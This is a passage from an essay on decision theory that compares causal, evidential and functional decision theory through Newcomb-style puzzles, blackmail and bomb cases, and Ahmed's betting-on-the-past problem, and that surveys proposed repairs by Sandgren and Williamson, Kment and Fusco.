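Parfit discusses the theory that each person should do whatever is best for himself. In an example he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe. Opening it would not make the family safe, because the robber would still have a reason to kill the witnesses. The man drinks a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. Threats now have no effect on him, so the robber gains nothing by making them.

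While the drug lasts, the man does things that are bad for him. Under the theory, these acts are irrational, but drinking the drug was rational. Parfit sees no contradiction, because the theory gives the man the aim of making his life go well, and drinking the drug served that aim. Parfit accepts that such a theory can imply that a person cannot avoid acting irrationally. The agent in the surgery case is in this position, because under CDT she acts irrationally either by refusing the operation or by taking only one box afterward.

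Parfit's defense separates the truth of a theory from the benefits of following it. If a tyrant were going to kill everyone who doubted that the Earth is flat, people would have good reason to make themselves believe it is flat, but the Earth would still be round. CDT's opponents can reply that the comparison is unfair because the shape of the Earth has nothing to do with anyone's welfare, whereas a theory of rational choice is supposed to be about achieving one's goals.

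### The premise that the case against CDT needs

Critics of CDT often point out that agents who follow it end up with less money. Garfinkel sets out what else this argument needs:

1. Over their lifetimes, agents who use P_CDT get less expected utility than agents who use certain other procedures.
2. Agents should use the procedure that gives them the most expected utility over their lifetimes.
3. So agents should not use P_CDT.
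4. A correct criterion of rightness is never self-effacing. If agents should not use the procedure that matches a criterion, the criterion is false.
5. So R_CDT is false.

A supporter of R_CDT can accept the first three steps, because R_CDT itself recommends the surgery. The argument then depends on step 4, which Garfinkel calls "No Self-Effacement". He does not think anyone has an argument for this step that would persuade a supporter of CDT, and he rejects it because he finds a conflicting principle more convincing. That principle, "Don't Make Things Worse", is that it is not rational to take a decision that will definitely make things worse.

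The conflict appears if both boxes are transparent and the agent can have the operation beforehand. Having the operation is rational, since it is worth almost a million dollars to her. But it later makes her leave $1,000 that she can see and could pick up. "Don't Make Things Worse" implies that leaving the money is irrational, while "No Self-Effacement" implies that a procedure that was rational to adopt never leads to irrational acts. Anyone who thinks the operation is rational has to give up one of these principles.

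Bensinger replies by examining the procedure that CDT recommends adopting, which he calls "son-of-CDT". This procedure can be strange. Suppose that a CDT agent in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents can choose a new procedure for herself at noon. If someone is going to copy her at one o'clock, the copy will have the new procedure too, so choosing one that cooperates will get them both 2 instead of 1. If someone copied her at eleven, her choice at noon cannot affect the copy, and cooperating would lower her payoff by 1 whatever the copy does. CDT therefore recommends a procedure that cooperates with copies made after noon and defects against copies made before.

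Bensinger sees no principled reason for this cutoff. He adds that son-of-CDT sometimes makes things worse, so it lacks the feature that made CDT attractive, and that it still earns less than FDT. Garfinkel answers that a procedure's ugliness is no evidence against the criterion that recommends it. He also thinks that whether son-of-CDT earns less depends on which theory one uses to measure the earnings. Son-of-CDT is by definition the procedure whose adoption would *cause* the best results, so a supporter of R_CDT will not agree that FDT is better to adopt.

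Bensinger also considers someone who accepts R_CDT as the standard but thinks agents should run FDT. He says he does not understand what this combination would mean, and he suggests such a standard might have no practical effect. If accepting it does not change what anyone does or builds, it is unclear what its supporters are claiming.

Garfinkel can show that R_CDT has practical consequences as long as someone is still choosing a procedure. Under R_CDT, someone who is building two identical agents and wants both to do well should build them to cooperate. But if one of these agents already exists and can choose its own procedure, R_CDT implies that it should choose one that defects against the other. Bensinger's complaint is stronger once the operation is over, because R_CDT's verdict that the patient should take both boxes can no longer affect her choice. The verdict is useful only to someone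 who wants to judge that choice or learn from it.

### Rational choices that no program can always find

A standard can also be impossible to meet for any agent that runs on a computer, not just for one whose act is already fixed. Suppose someone offers an agent $1 to say correctly whether a certain program will ever stop running. An agent that always does what is best for it would answer correctly for every program, so it could serve as a halting oracle, the imaginary device in Slepnev's version of updateless decision theory. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question correctly for every program, so perfect rationality in this sense is impossible for any computer.

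The agent can easily give the correct answer in each case, since it only has to say "yes" or "no", but no program has a method that finds the correct answer every time. The problem resembles that of opening the safe whose dial anyone can turn, except that more time is not enough to solve it in general. A criterion of rightness can still count the correct answer as the better choice in each case, even though no decision procedure could always satisfy it.

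The computer scientist Jan Leike proposes a weaker requirement, that the ideal agent be *limit computable*, because he thinks an ideal is useless if ordinary computers cannot approximate it. An agent is limit computable if some program can produce a series of guesses about what the agent would do, revising them only a finite number of times before settling on the right answer. The program does not have to indicate when it has settled.

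The halting question itself passes this test. A computer can run the program in question, answering "it never stops" at first and switching to "it stops" if the program halts. The answer changes at most once and is eventually correct. But an agent that has to answer by noon will be wrong about a program that stops at one o'clock. Leike's requirement therefore excludes ideals that computers cannot approach at all, but it does not guarantee that any agent will meet the standard when it has to act.

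A standard that judges an agent by its own limited beliefs avoids much of this problem. An agent that reasonably thinks the program has a 70% chance of stopping should answer "yes", even if the program never stops. The problem arises for standards that require an agent to know every logical truth, as ordinary probability theory does.

### Choosing the output of a decision function

FDT changes what the agent is choosing. A decision function is a rule that takes what an agent believes, wants and observes, and gives an act as its output. If *f* is the agent's function, *x* is her situation and *a* is a possible output, then the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares propose scores *a* by

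$$EU(a) = \sum_i P(O_i \text{ if } f(x)=a)\cdot U(O_i),$$

where O₁, O₂ and so on are the possible outcomes. CDT supposes only that she performs a physical act. FDT supposes that the function has a certain output, and this affects everything that depends on the function, including an accurate model of it in a predictor's mind.

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast a predictor with a disease to show what depends on an agent's decision function. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking itself is harmless and is worth 1,000 to the agent, while avoiding the cancer is worth 1,000,000. Standard EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. FDT recommends smoking, because the lesion does not contain a model of her decision function. Her chance of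 cancer is therefore the same whichever output she supposes the function has, and smoking adds 1,000.

CDT agrees about smoking, and a CDT agent would also accept a binding commitment to take one box if she could make it before the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an agent who follows FDT gets the same benefit without the commitment, since she can take one box when the time comes.

The philosopher William MacAskill objects that comparing FDT with CDT and EDT is a mistake, because FDT describes a good decision procedure, whereas CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness. Bensinger disagrees, saying that researchers at his institute also care mostly about the criterion of rightness, and that FDT concerns which outputs an agent gives, not how it reaches them. An agent that never thinks about functions could satisfy FDT if it gave the right output in every situation.

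### Two transparent boxes

The question of impossible acts arises most clearly in a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. The small box contains $1,000. The large box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if he expected her to take both. Suppose again that the predictor is never wrong.

Her decision function now needs an output for each thing she might see. There are four possible functions:

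| If she sees the large box full | If she sees it empty | What a perfect predictor can do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes only the large box | Takes only the large box | Fill it | $1,000,000 |
| Takes only the large box | Takes both | Fill it or leave it empty | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Takes both | Takes only the large box | Neither | No correct prediction exists |
| Takes both | Takes both | Leave it empty | $1,000 |

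An agent who would take only the large box whatever she saw is certain to get $1,000,000, so hers is the best function to have. Part of that function is to take the large box even if it is empty, leaving $1,000 behind. She never has to do this, because if the predictor left the box empty, she would take only that box and the prediction would be wrong. That part of the function is still useful, because it rules out the second possibility in the table's second row, where the agent ends up with $1,000. A threat to retaliate can work the same way, by preventing the attack so that no one has to carry out the threat.

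So FDT recommends an output for a situation that no agent who follows the recommendation can be in. Everyone who sees an empty box will take both boxes, since otherwise the predictor would have filled it. If FDT's advice to take only the empty box were meant for the person looking at it, it would always reach someone certain to disobey. It makes more sense as advice about which function to have.

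Bensinger argues against CDT on the grounds that it relies on impossible outcomes. A perfect predictor never lets anyone leave with $1,001,000 or with nothing, yet CDT recommends two-boxing by comparing $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and $1,000 with nothing. He doesn't think agents should try to achieve outcomes that the problem's description rules out. Garfinkel replies that taking only an empty box, and so leaving with nothing, is also ruled out. If nobody should do what is ruled out, then no one who sees an empty box should take only that box. But with a perfect predictor, only people who see an empty box take both boxes, so two-boxing would never be irrational.

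A defender of FDT can answer that the instruction to take the empty box is meant to ensure that the agent never finds the box empty, not to make the agent leave with nothing. A commenter on Schwarz's post *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) quotes Soares as making a more general claim, that all decision-making power comes from "the ability to induce contradictions". On this view, an algorithm compares acts so that it would be contradictory for it to output one of the worse ones, and a good decision procedure is supposed to make it impossible for the agent to act differently.

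### Schwarz's objection that FDT changes the question

Schwarz thinks that FDT addresses a different question from the one the agent is asking. Suppose that she can see $1,000,000 in the large box. She would get $1,001,000 if she took both boxes and $1,000,000 if she took only the large one. FDT instead requires her to consider what would be in the boxes if FDT recommended each act. If it recommended taking both, the large box would probably be empty, but she can see that it is full.

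Schwarz sharpens the objection with a blackmail example. A man has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay. According to FDT, the man should refuse, because if his decision function refused, the blackmailer would probably have left him alone. Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table". The man is already facing the threat, and he will never face another like it, so refusing cannot earn him a useful reputation.

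This also shows how FDT can evaluate an act using situations in which nobody performs it. If the man were not being blackmailed, he would have no demand to refuse. FDT's formula allows for this, since an outcome in which the function's output is to refuse blackmail can be one in which the blackmail never happens. This makes it misleading to say that FDT compares what would happen if the man paid with what would happen if he refused.

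The commenter who quoted Soares objects that with a perfect blackmailer, a man who follows FDT would never receive the threat. The bad result would be impossible, so it seems unfair to count it against FDT. Schwarz answers that he meant a blackmailer who is very reliable but sometimes wrong. An agent who follows FDT can then receive the threat, refuse to pay and be ruined. The commenter says such cases must be rare, so FDT still does better on average. Schwarz agrees that it often does, but he thinks a better test of a theory is how well its advice turns out across many decision problems, however the agents came to face them.

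In another of his examples, even the average does not clearly favor FDT. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children. But he already exists, and nothing he does now can change that. A man in his position who followed CDT would have no children and a better life.

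Schwarz suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares could have the agent suppose that she is the *kind* of agent who takes one box, instead of supposing that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. Some possible agents do take one box, so this supposition is not a counterpossible. The change would not answer Schwarz's main objection, since she would still be asking about something other than the choice in front of her.

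### The bomb

MacAskill's Bomb case tests FDT with an almost perfect predictor. In Garfinkel's version, a predictor who errs once in a trillion cases puts $1,000,000 in a transparent box if he expects the agent to open it. Otherwise, he puts in a bomb that will kill anyone who opens the box. The agent walks in and sees the bomb. She can leave unharmed, and she badly wants to live.

Suppose, to make the comparison definite, that the predictor forecasts what she would do if she saw the bomb. Let death be worth −1,000,000,000 and leaving 0. The value of each decision function before the prediction is:

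- Open the box even if it contains the bomb: about 1,000,000 from the money, minus a one-in-a-trillion chance of death, which lowers the value by only 0.001.
- Open the box only if it contains the money: about 0, because the predictor will almost certainly put in the bomb.

FDT recommends that the agent open the box even when she sees the bomb and opening the box will kill her. "Don't Make Things Worse" requires her to leave. Under MacAskill's similar principle, "Guaranteed Payoffs", an agent who is certain of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff.

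Garfinkel finds opening the box deeply irrational. However, he does not think it would be irrational for the agent to take a pill beforehand that would make her open it, because the pill would almost certainly bring her $1,000,000. He considers this another case in which it is rational to make oneself act irrationally later.

Abram Demski replies that the description of the problem already favors FDT. In the version he discusses, the predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, so someone who follows FDT is overwhelmingly likely to do better. If she sees the bomb and complains about FDT, she is like a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and then called the bet foolish. Demski thinks that a decision problem is incomplete unless it explains how agents come to face it, and that a theory should be judged by how agents who follow it do across all the situations that process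 might produce. If the description said only that one act is fatal and the other harmless, with no predictor, FDT too would recommend the harmless act.

This is a good defense of having a decision function that opens the box. It is less convincing as advice to someone looking at the bomb, because the gambler has already lost her money, whereas the agent can still leave. Bensinger replies that, given determinism, an agent who planned to open the box but changes her mind at the last moment had a decision function that refuses all along, and was wrong about herself. The predictor probably foresaw this, which is why the box contains a bomb.

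But if Bensinger is right, almost nobody who finds a bomb will follow FDT's advice to open the box. Imagine a trillion agents who would open the box and a trillion who would not. On average, only one of the first trillion will see a bomb, while nearly all of the second trillion will. So anyone who finds a bomb should be almost certain that she is going to leave, even if she sincerely accepts FDT. The predictor's rare errors also mean that FDT's supporters cannot say, as they can with a perfect predictor, that nobody who follows the advice will ever be harmed by it.

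### What a designer compares

An engineer who builds agents can treat Bomb as a question about which program to install. Like the outside observer in the five-and-ten problem, she can compare different programs without supposing anything impossible. If she expects her agents to meet Newcomb's predictor often and wants them to earn money, she should build one-boxers, and supporters of CDT can agree.

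Even so, no single design is always best. Schwarz points out that a sensible engineer would not give her agents FDT if someone were punishing agents for using it. She could also change what her agents want. A CDT agent who cares about its twin as much as about itself will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and one with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer.

Yudkowsky and Soares would set aside the environment that punishes FDT because they consider it unfair. Their example of an unfair problem is a predictor who rewards only agents that always choose the act whose name comes first in the alphabet. Those rewards do not show that choosing alphabetically is rational. They think Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds to which boxes an agent takes, not to how it decides. MacAskill replies that nobody has defined the class of fair problems or shown why success in it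 matters. Schwarz notes that CDT's supporters can also deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, since the result depends on a box's contents, which the agent cannot affect.

Garfinkel raises a further difficulty about what to hold constant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents, changing one agent's program from cooperating to defecting raises its payoff from 2 to 3 if the other still cooperates. Changing both programs lowers each payoff from 2 to 1. Which program performs better therefore depends on whether the designer imagines changing one agent or both. If she is building both, the answer is clear. If someone else has already built one of them, she faces the same question that divides CDT and FDT.

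The designer may also be deterministic. Garfinkel notes that only one choice of program is then consistent with the state of the world when the designer chooses, so an argument against recommending impossible acts would apply to the designer as well. Bensinger accepts that the designer is in the same position as the agents she builds, but he does not think this is a problem. He says that deliberation determines the one possible decision by considering alternatives that an omniscient observer would know to be impossible. The designer can consider these alternatives because she does not yet know which program she will choose.

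## The view that the theory fails when the agent knows its act is fixed

In most decisions, determinism makes no trouble for an agent as long as she doesn't know which act she will choose. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella may be sure that the past has settled what she will do, but how wet she gets depends on the rain. Philosophers have described other choices, in which the payoffs depend on what the past has settled. In these, CDT seems to give plainly bad advice because it counts outcomes that the agent knows determinism rules out. If it does, the dilemma has some force for any agent who takes seriously the idea that facts beyond her influence determine her act.

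### Betting on the Past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed presents the best-known case in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Billy has a slip of paper in his pocket with a statement, P, written on it. Suzie must take one of two bets on P:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Billy then tells her that P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now. Suzie believes him and also believes in determinism.

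If she takes Bet 2, the past determined that she would, so P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. She can work this out before she chooses, and Ahmed concludes that she should take Bet 2. EDT also recommends Bet 2, since the value of Bet 2 is 1 and the value of Bet 1 is −1.

CDT recommends Bet 1. Suzie cannot affect the past, so the probability that P is true, *p*, must be the same for both bets:

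- Bet 1: 10*p* − 1 × (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1
- Bet 2: 1*p* − 10 × (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10

Bet 1 is ahead by 9 whatever *p* is, so CDT ranks a bet she is certain to lose above one she is certain to win.

Determinism rules out two of the four outcomes in the table. Suzie could win $10 only by taking Bet 1 when the past determined that she would take Bet 2, and she could lose $10 only by taking Bet 2 when the past determined that she would take Bet 1. CDT gives weight to both outcomes, and Bet 1 looks better only because of them. If P is true, CDT compares an impossible gain of $10 from Bet 1 with a possible gain of $1 from Bet 2. If P is false, it compares a possible loss of $1 from Bet 1 with an impossible loss of $10 from Bet 2.

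Ahmed makes P precise because a supporter of CDT might look for a loophole in its wording. Suzie raises her hand to take Bet 1 and lowers it to take Bet 2. P is the proposition that the condition of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of the actual world, determines that she lowers her hand. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if she had chosen differently, a small miracle would have occurred beforehand, so the laws would have been slightly different. But P is about the actual laws, so its truth depends only on the state of the world on that date, which would have been the same whichever bet she took.

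The argument doesn't require Suzie to be free in any demanding sense. Sandgren and Williamson quote Ahmed as saying that decision theory should apply to the "decisions" people actually face, whether or not an incompatibilist would call them free.

### Betting on the laws

Ahmed's companion case is about the laws of nature. In Elga's version (*Confession of a causal decision theorist*, 2021), D is the claim that the laws of some deterministic theory, such as Newtonian mechanics, hold without exception. An agent who thinks D is probably true can endorse it by raising her hand or deny it by keeping her hand down. She cares only about being right, so it seems obvious that she should endorse D.

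CDT combined with Lewis's counterfactuals does not recommend this. To use invented numbers, suppose she is 90% confident of D and thinks that, if D is true, the past is equally likely to determine either answer. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

| | Probability | Value of endorsing D | Value of denying D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is true, and the past determines that she endorses it | 45% | 1 | 1 |
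| D is true, and the past determines that she denies it | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| D is false | 10% | 0 | 1 |

The odd entry is the 1 for denying a true theory. If D is true and the past determines that she endorses it, she would have denied it only if a small miracle had happened. A miracle is an exception to D, so D would have been false and her denial correct. Endorsing D therefore scores 0.45 and denying it scores 0.55, even though she is 90% sure it is true. Kment proves that on this form of CDT, denying a deterministic theory never scores lower than endorsing it, however confident the agent is that the theory is true.

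One response is to change the theory of counterfactuals. The philosopher Cian Dorr argues that if a deterministic agent had acted differently, the past would have been different but the laws would have been the same. According to the blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, CDT then gives the answers that Ahmed wants, though Ahmed objects to basing a decision theory on a kind of dependence that isn't causal. Kment shows that the problem returns in another form. Let P be the proposition that the laws, whatever they are, combine with the *actual* condition of the universe yesterday to determine that Suzie takes Bet 2. On Dorr's view, the laws would have been the same whichever bet she took, and so would P's truth value, so CDT again recommends the sure loser.

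Still others think the trouble lies in counterfactuals. McNamara traces it to the combination of classic CDT, which relies on counterfactuals, and the standard theory of how they work. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, argues that knowing the consequences of a choice in advance creates no new problem for CDT. He thinks some of the supposed problems are not problems, some belong to theories of counterfactuals, and the rest are old problems in a new form.

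### Elga's challenge

If the fault lies in how CDT supposes that an agent takes an option, a better method of supposing might fix it. EDT and the usual forms of CDT differ only in how they adjust the agent's probabilities when they suppose that she takes an option. Elga proves that no way of adjusting these probabilities yields a theory that recommends both endorsing D and two-boxing in a Newcomb problem about the past.

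In this Newcomb problem, H is the proposition that the condition of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, implies that the agent raises her hand now. She strongly wants H to be true but slightly prefers to keep her hand down. Since she can't affect H, the reasoning that favors two-boxing also favors keeping her hand down.

Let P<sub>R</sub> be her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P<sub>K</sub> her probabilities on the supposition that she keeps it down.

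- Endorsing D beats denying it only if P<sub>K</sub>(not D) is less than P<sub>R</sub>(D).
- Keeping her hand down is better in every version of the Newcomb problem, however slight her preference for it, only if P<sub>R</sub>(H) is no greater than P<sub>K</sub>(H).
- If D is true and she raises her hand, H must be true, so P<sub>R</sub>(D) is no greater than P<sub>R</sub>(H).
- If H is true and she keeps her hand down, D must be false, so P<sub>K</sub>(H) is no greater than P<sub>K</sub>(not D).

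Together these give

$$P_R(D)\le P_R(H)\le P_K(H)\le P_K(\text{not } D)<P_R(D),$$

which would make a number smaller than itself.

Supporters of CDT often tell agents to hold fixed their opinions about everything they cannot influence. In these cases agents can influence neither D nor H, so supposing either act must leave the probabilities of D and H unchanged. The same reasoning then shows that P(D) ≤ P(H) ≤ P(not D). So an agent who is more than 50% confident of a deterministic theory cannot follow the instruction.

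Elga concludes that supporters of causal decision theory must give up the obvious answer about the laws, two-boxing when the prediction comes from the past itself, or the method of evaluating options by supposition.

### Whether there is anything to decide

Pruss reaches a stronger conclusion, which applies to every choice a convinced determinist makes. He imagines Fred, who knows everything except what the agent will choose and what her choice will cause, and who wants only what is good for her. Ideally, she would choose the option that Fred would be most pleased to hear she had chosen. She doesn't know what Fred knows, so she has to estimate how good each option is given his knowledge. But in a deterministic world, Fred's knowledge of the past and the laws is compatible with only one option. The other option has no value given what he knows, because the calculation would begin from a contradiction.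 A determinist who compares two options therefore knows that one of the values she is trying to estimate does not exist.

Pruss infers that under determinism, only people who are wrong about the basic structure of reality can choose rationally. He then suggests that rational choice requires no such mistake, and that determinism is therefore false. One picture of deliberation is weak support for these conclusions. The person with the umbrella can use a weather forecast to compare getting wet with staying dry, without asking what Fred would think.

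Sandgren and Williamson report a related argument by the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel. He held that an agent who faces a perfect predictor cannot consistently think that both acts are open to her, because that would mean treating a false prediction as possible. Unlike Levi's worry about self-prediction, Sobel's argument applies even if the agent has no idea which act she will choose. If Sobel is right, Suzie faces no decision, so CDT gives her no bad advice. Sandgren and Williamson reply that in a deterministic world the past and the laws amount to a perfect predictor of everything, so Sobel's argument would imply that nobody in such a world ever faces a decision.

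James Joyce's version avoids this result by making the answer depend on how one describes the choice. A determinist deciding whether to take an umbrella can describe the possibilities as rain and no rain, neither of which settles what she will do. Suzie's payoffs depend on whether P is true, so she has to consider possibilities that differ on P, and these do settle what she will do. Joyce says she is only finding something out, and that whatever she does, she could not have done otherwise and so could not have done better.

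Sandgren and Williamson answer with a bet that has three possible backgrounds:

| | P (determines the second bet) | Q (determines the first bet) | R (determines the first bet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| Second bet | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Barbara is nearly certain of Q, and Ian is nearly certain of R. It seems Barbara should take the second bet and Ian the first, but if neither faces a decision, there is no advice to give either of them.

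Joyce also suggests that an agent who is unsure whether determinism is true should consider only the possibility that it is false when she deliberates. Kment thinks this leads to absurd gambles. Suppose someone very confident of determinism must bet on whether it is true. A bet on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. A bet against determinism loses $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, she should bet against determinism, risking $1,000,000 to win $1.

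### Leaving out outcomes that would break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson accept that Suzie faces a decision and change how CDT evaluates it. For each option, their theory leaves out every outcome she is certain would violate the laws, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates as CDT does. This leaves only losing $1 for Bet 1 and only winning $1 for Bet 2, so she should take Bet 2. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the theory leaves nothing out, so it still recommends two-boxing.

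To argue for leaving these outcomes out, they describe another determinist, Simone. She is offered a bet on a statement about the past that she is 99% sure is true. The bet would win her a car worth $10,000 if the statement is true and lose her $10 if it is false. But she knows that if the statement is true, the past determines that she does not bet. CDT values the bet at 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = 9,899.90. Sandgren and Williamson agree that "if I bet, I would win a car" is probably true. But they say this gives her no reason to bet, because she could win only if the laws were different, and acting in that hope would be wishful thinking.

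Sandgren and Williamson's theory also covers agents whose options are only partly settled. Suppose there are three options, and each possible background rules out exactly one of them. The first option is worth 100 against the background that rules it out and nothing otherwise. Each of the others is worth 10 whenever the background allows it. The agent always has two options left, so she faces a real decision. If she is confident enough that the background rules out the first option, CDT recommends that option. Their theory assigns it a value of 0 and the others a value of 10.

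One problem is that the theory depends on certainty. If Suzie is only 99% sure that the past settles her bet, she can't be certain that winning $10 would break a law. If the theory leaves out only outcomes that she is certain would break a law, it recommends Bet 1 again. It could instead leave out any outcome that she is at least 99% sure would break a law, but then a drop in her confidence to 98.99% could reverse the advice. Sandgren and Williamson do not choose between these versions.

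The theory also doesn't solve the bet on the laws. Kment reports that its inventors have proposed two additions. One evaluates an act at impossible worlds, where the past and the laws both stay the same and the agent acts differently anyway. The other denies that the bet on the laws is a genuine decision, which is awkward for philosophers who reject the same reply about Betting on the Past.

Kment's own counterexample adds a coin tossed yesterday, with a 40% chance of heads. If the agent raises her arm, she wins $1 if the coin landed heads *or* the past determined that she would not raise it. If she keeps her arm down, she wins $1 if the coin landed tails *and* the past determined that she would keep it down. A determinist can see that she has a 40% chance of winning if she raises her arm, since she then wins only with heads, and a 60% chance if she keeps it down, since she then wins with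 tails. But she could raise her arm and win without breaking any law, since the coin may have landed heads. On Kment's reading, the theory therefore excludes no possibilities from its calculation, and it still counts the chance that she raises her arm and wins because the past determined that she wouldn't. If she thinks it 50% likely that the past determined this, raising her arm scores 0.7 and keeping it down scores 0.3.

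### Kment's weighted average

Kment proposes that an agent should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts her decision does not affect. This also offers an answer to Pruss. The agent may not know whether an option has a value given those facts, but she can estimate what its value is if it has one.

The resulting theory combines EDT and CDT. Call an agent's choice "fixed" if facts that her decision does not affect determine whether she takes option A. Call A "possible" if it is compatible with those facts. Then

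$$U(A) = P(\text{fixed} \mid A\text{ possible})\times EDT(A) + P(\text{not fixed} \mid A\text{ possible})\times CDT(A),$$

where EDT(A) is the option's value according to EDT if the choice is fixed, and CDT(A) is its value according to CDT if it is not. Suzie is certain that her choice is fixed, so only the EDT part counts, and she should take Bet 2.

One of Kment's examples uses both parts. An agent must assert or deny a deterministic law, L, and a right answer is worth 1. She considers three possibilities:

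- 60%: L is true, and the past determines that she denies it.
- 10%: L is true, and the past determines that she asserts it.
- 30%: L is false, and nothing determines her answer.

Asserting L is compatible with the last two possibilities. Rescaled to sum to 100%, their probabilities are 25% and 75%, so asserting L is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25. Denying L is compatible with the possibilities that began at 60% and 30%. Their probabilities become two-thirds and one-third, so denying L is worth ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 1, or about 0.33.

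So on Kment's view, she should deny L, a law she is 70% sure is true. Kment stipulates that if nothing determines her answer, she has a one-in-seven chance of asserting L. Pure EDT then recommends asserting L, because it assigns 0.7 to asserting it and 0.3 to denying it. Kment finds his verdict plausible on reflection, because most of her confidence in L comes from a possibility in which she can't assert it. In terms of Elga's challenge, he gives up the rule that an agent should always endorse a deterministic theory she thinks is probably true.

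He also gives up two-boxing in many versions of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, the agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, and, independently of this, she is 50% confident that her choice is fixed. Assuming that an option is possible lowers the probability that her choice is fixed from one-half to one-third.

- One-boxing: ⅓ × 990,000 + ⅔ × 500,000 ≈ 663,000
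- Two-boxing: ⅓ × 11,000 + ⅔ × 501,000 ≈ 338,000

With these numbers, Kment's theory recommends one-boxing unless her confidence that her choice is fixed is below about 0.2%. Most people who think about determinism would probably be at least that confident, so the theory would recommend that they take one box. Supporters of CDT may feel that this repair concedes the case that led them to CDT.

Kment's theory also changes its advice abruptly. If the agent is certain that the past makes one of the acts 99.99% likely without determining it, one-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000, so the theory recommends two-boxing. If she becomes certain that the past determines her act, one-boxing is worth 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000, so it recommends one-boxing. Kment replies that the jump follows from evaluating each option on the assumption that it is possible, which he thinks is reasonable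 for other reasons. A critic could treat the jump as a reason to doubt that assumption.

### Letting deliberation change the probabilities

Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023) defends CDT without restricting what the theory counts. She accepts Elga's proof, but points out that the proof assumes the agent uses the same probabilities in both problems. An agent may change her predictions about herself as she deliberates, like the woman aiming at the king in Joyce's example. Fusco treats the laws as an extremely reliable predictor, so when the agent changes her mind about what she will do, she also changes her mind about what the laws and the past predicted.

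Fusco's example is a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted the woman would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted the woman would go. The woman starts out 75% confident that she will stay, so staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. As she heads for the bus, she grows more confident that the money is in Secaucus. Once she is more than 40% confident of this, going is worth more. Either act can therefore look better by the time she finishes deliberating.

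In a second problem, a predictor has put $20 in the woman's bank account if she predicted that the woman would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus. This is a Newcomb problem, so CDT recommends going, whatever the woman believes. She can start both problems with the same beliefs but stay in Hoboken in the first and leave in the second. Both choices can be right by CDT's standards, because her beliefs have changed by the time she acts. Fusco gives the same account of Elga's cases. An agent betting on the laws can become confident that she will raise her hand, and therefore that the past led to her raising it. In the Newcomb problem about the past, she becomes confident of the opposite.

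Elga could reply that the agent might face both problems at once. Fusco answers that this would be a new problem with combined payoffs, and not usually a Newcomb problem. If keeping her arm down earns $1,000 and a correct bet on the laws earns $2,000, the agent can reasonably raise her arm. If the correct bet earns only $100, she should keep it down.

The calculation still includes impossible combinations of act and prediction. A woman who has become certain that she is going to Secaucus compares the $15 she would find there with finding nothing in Hoboken, although staying in Hoboken would contradict a prediction she is sure is right. Fusco does not say whether the past or the laws of nature would have been different if she had stayed, and thinks the agent can choose without settling this.

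This flexibility makes the advice less definite. The philosopher Brian Skyrms's version of CDT, which uses gradual updating rules like Joyce's, would have the woman stay in Hoboken with $10. Fusco's theory permits her either to stay or to go and collect $15.

Fusco's defense also does not help Suzie. Bet 1 is worth 9 more than Bet 2 at every value of *p*, so no change in her beliefs can make CDT recommend Bet 2. As she becomes certain that she will take Bet 1, *p* falls to 0 and the bets are worth −1 and −10. She loses $1 and thinks she has avoided losing $10, although she knew from the start that anyone who takes Bet 2 wins.

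### When the agent knows which act is fixed

Suzie knows that the past has settled her act, but not which act it is. The repairs by Sandgren and Williamson and by Kment depend on this ignorance. Suppose the program choosing between the bills becomes certain that the past and the laws determine that it takes the $5. Every outcome of taking the $10 would then break a law, so Sandgren and Williamson's theory excludes them all and does not permit that act. Kment's theory evaluates taking the $10 on the assumption that doing so is possible. That assumption now has a probability of zero, so the value of the $10 is undefined, as it is in EDT. Both theories can then recommend only the $5, which is the useless advice described in step 4 of the dilemma.

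CDT still assigns 10 to taking the $10 and 5 to taking the $5, because it evaluates each act by what would happen if the program did it, even if determinism rules that act out. This is also why CDT gives Suzie bad advice. The cases differ because a $10 bill is worth $10 whatever the past determined, but Suzie could get the $10 in Billy's bet only by doing what the past determined she would not do.

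## Does "should" imply "can"?

Step 3 of the dilemma relies on the principle that "should" implies "can". Philosophers usually call this "ought implies can", and most moral philosophers accept some version of it. They have mainly discussed promises and duties, so it is unclear how far their arguments apply to an act that only determinism rules out.

### Three claims in one slogan

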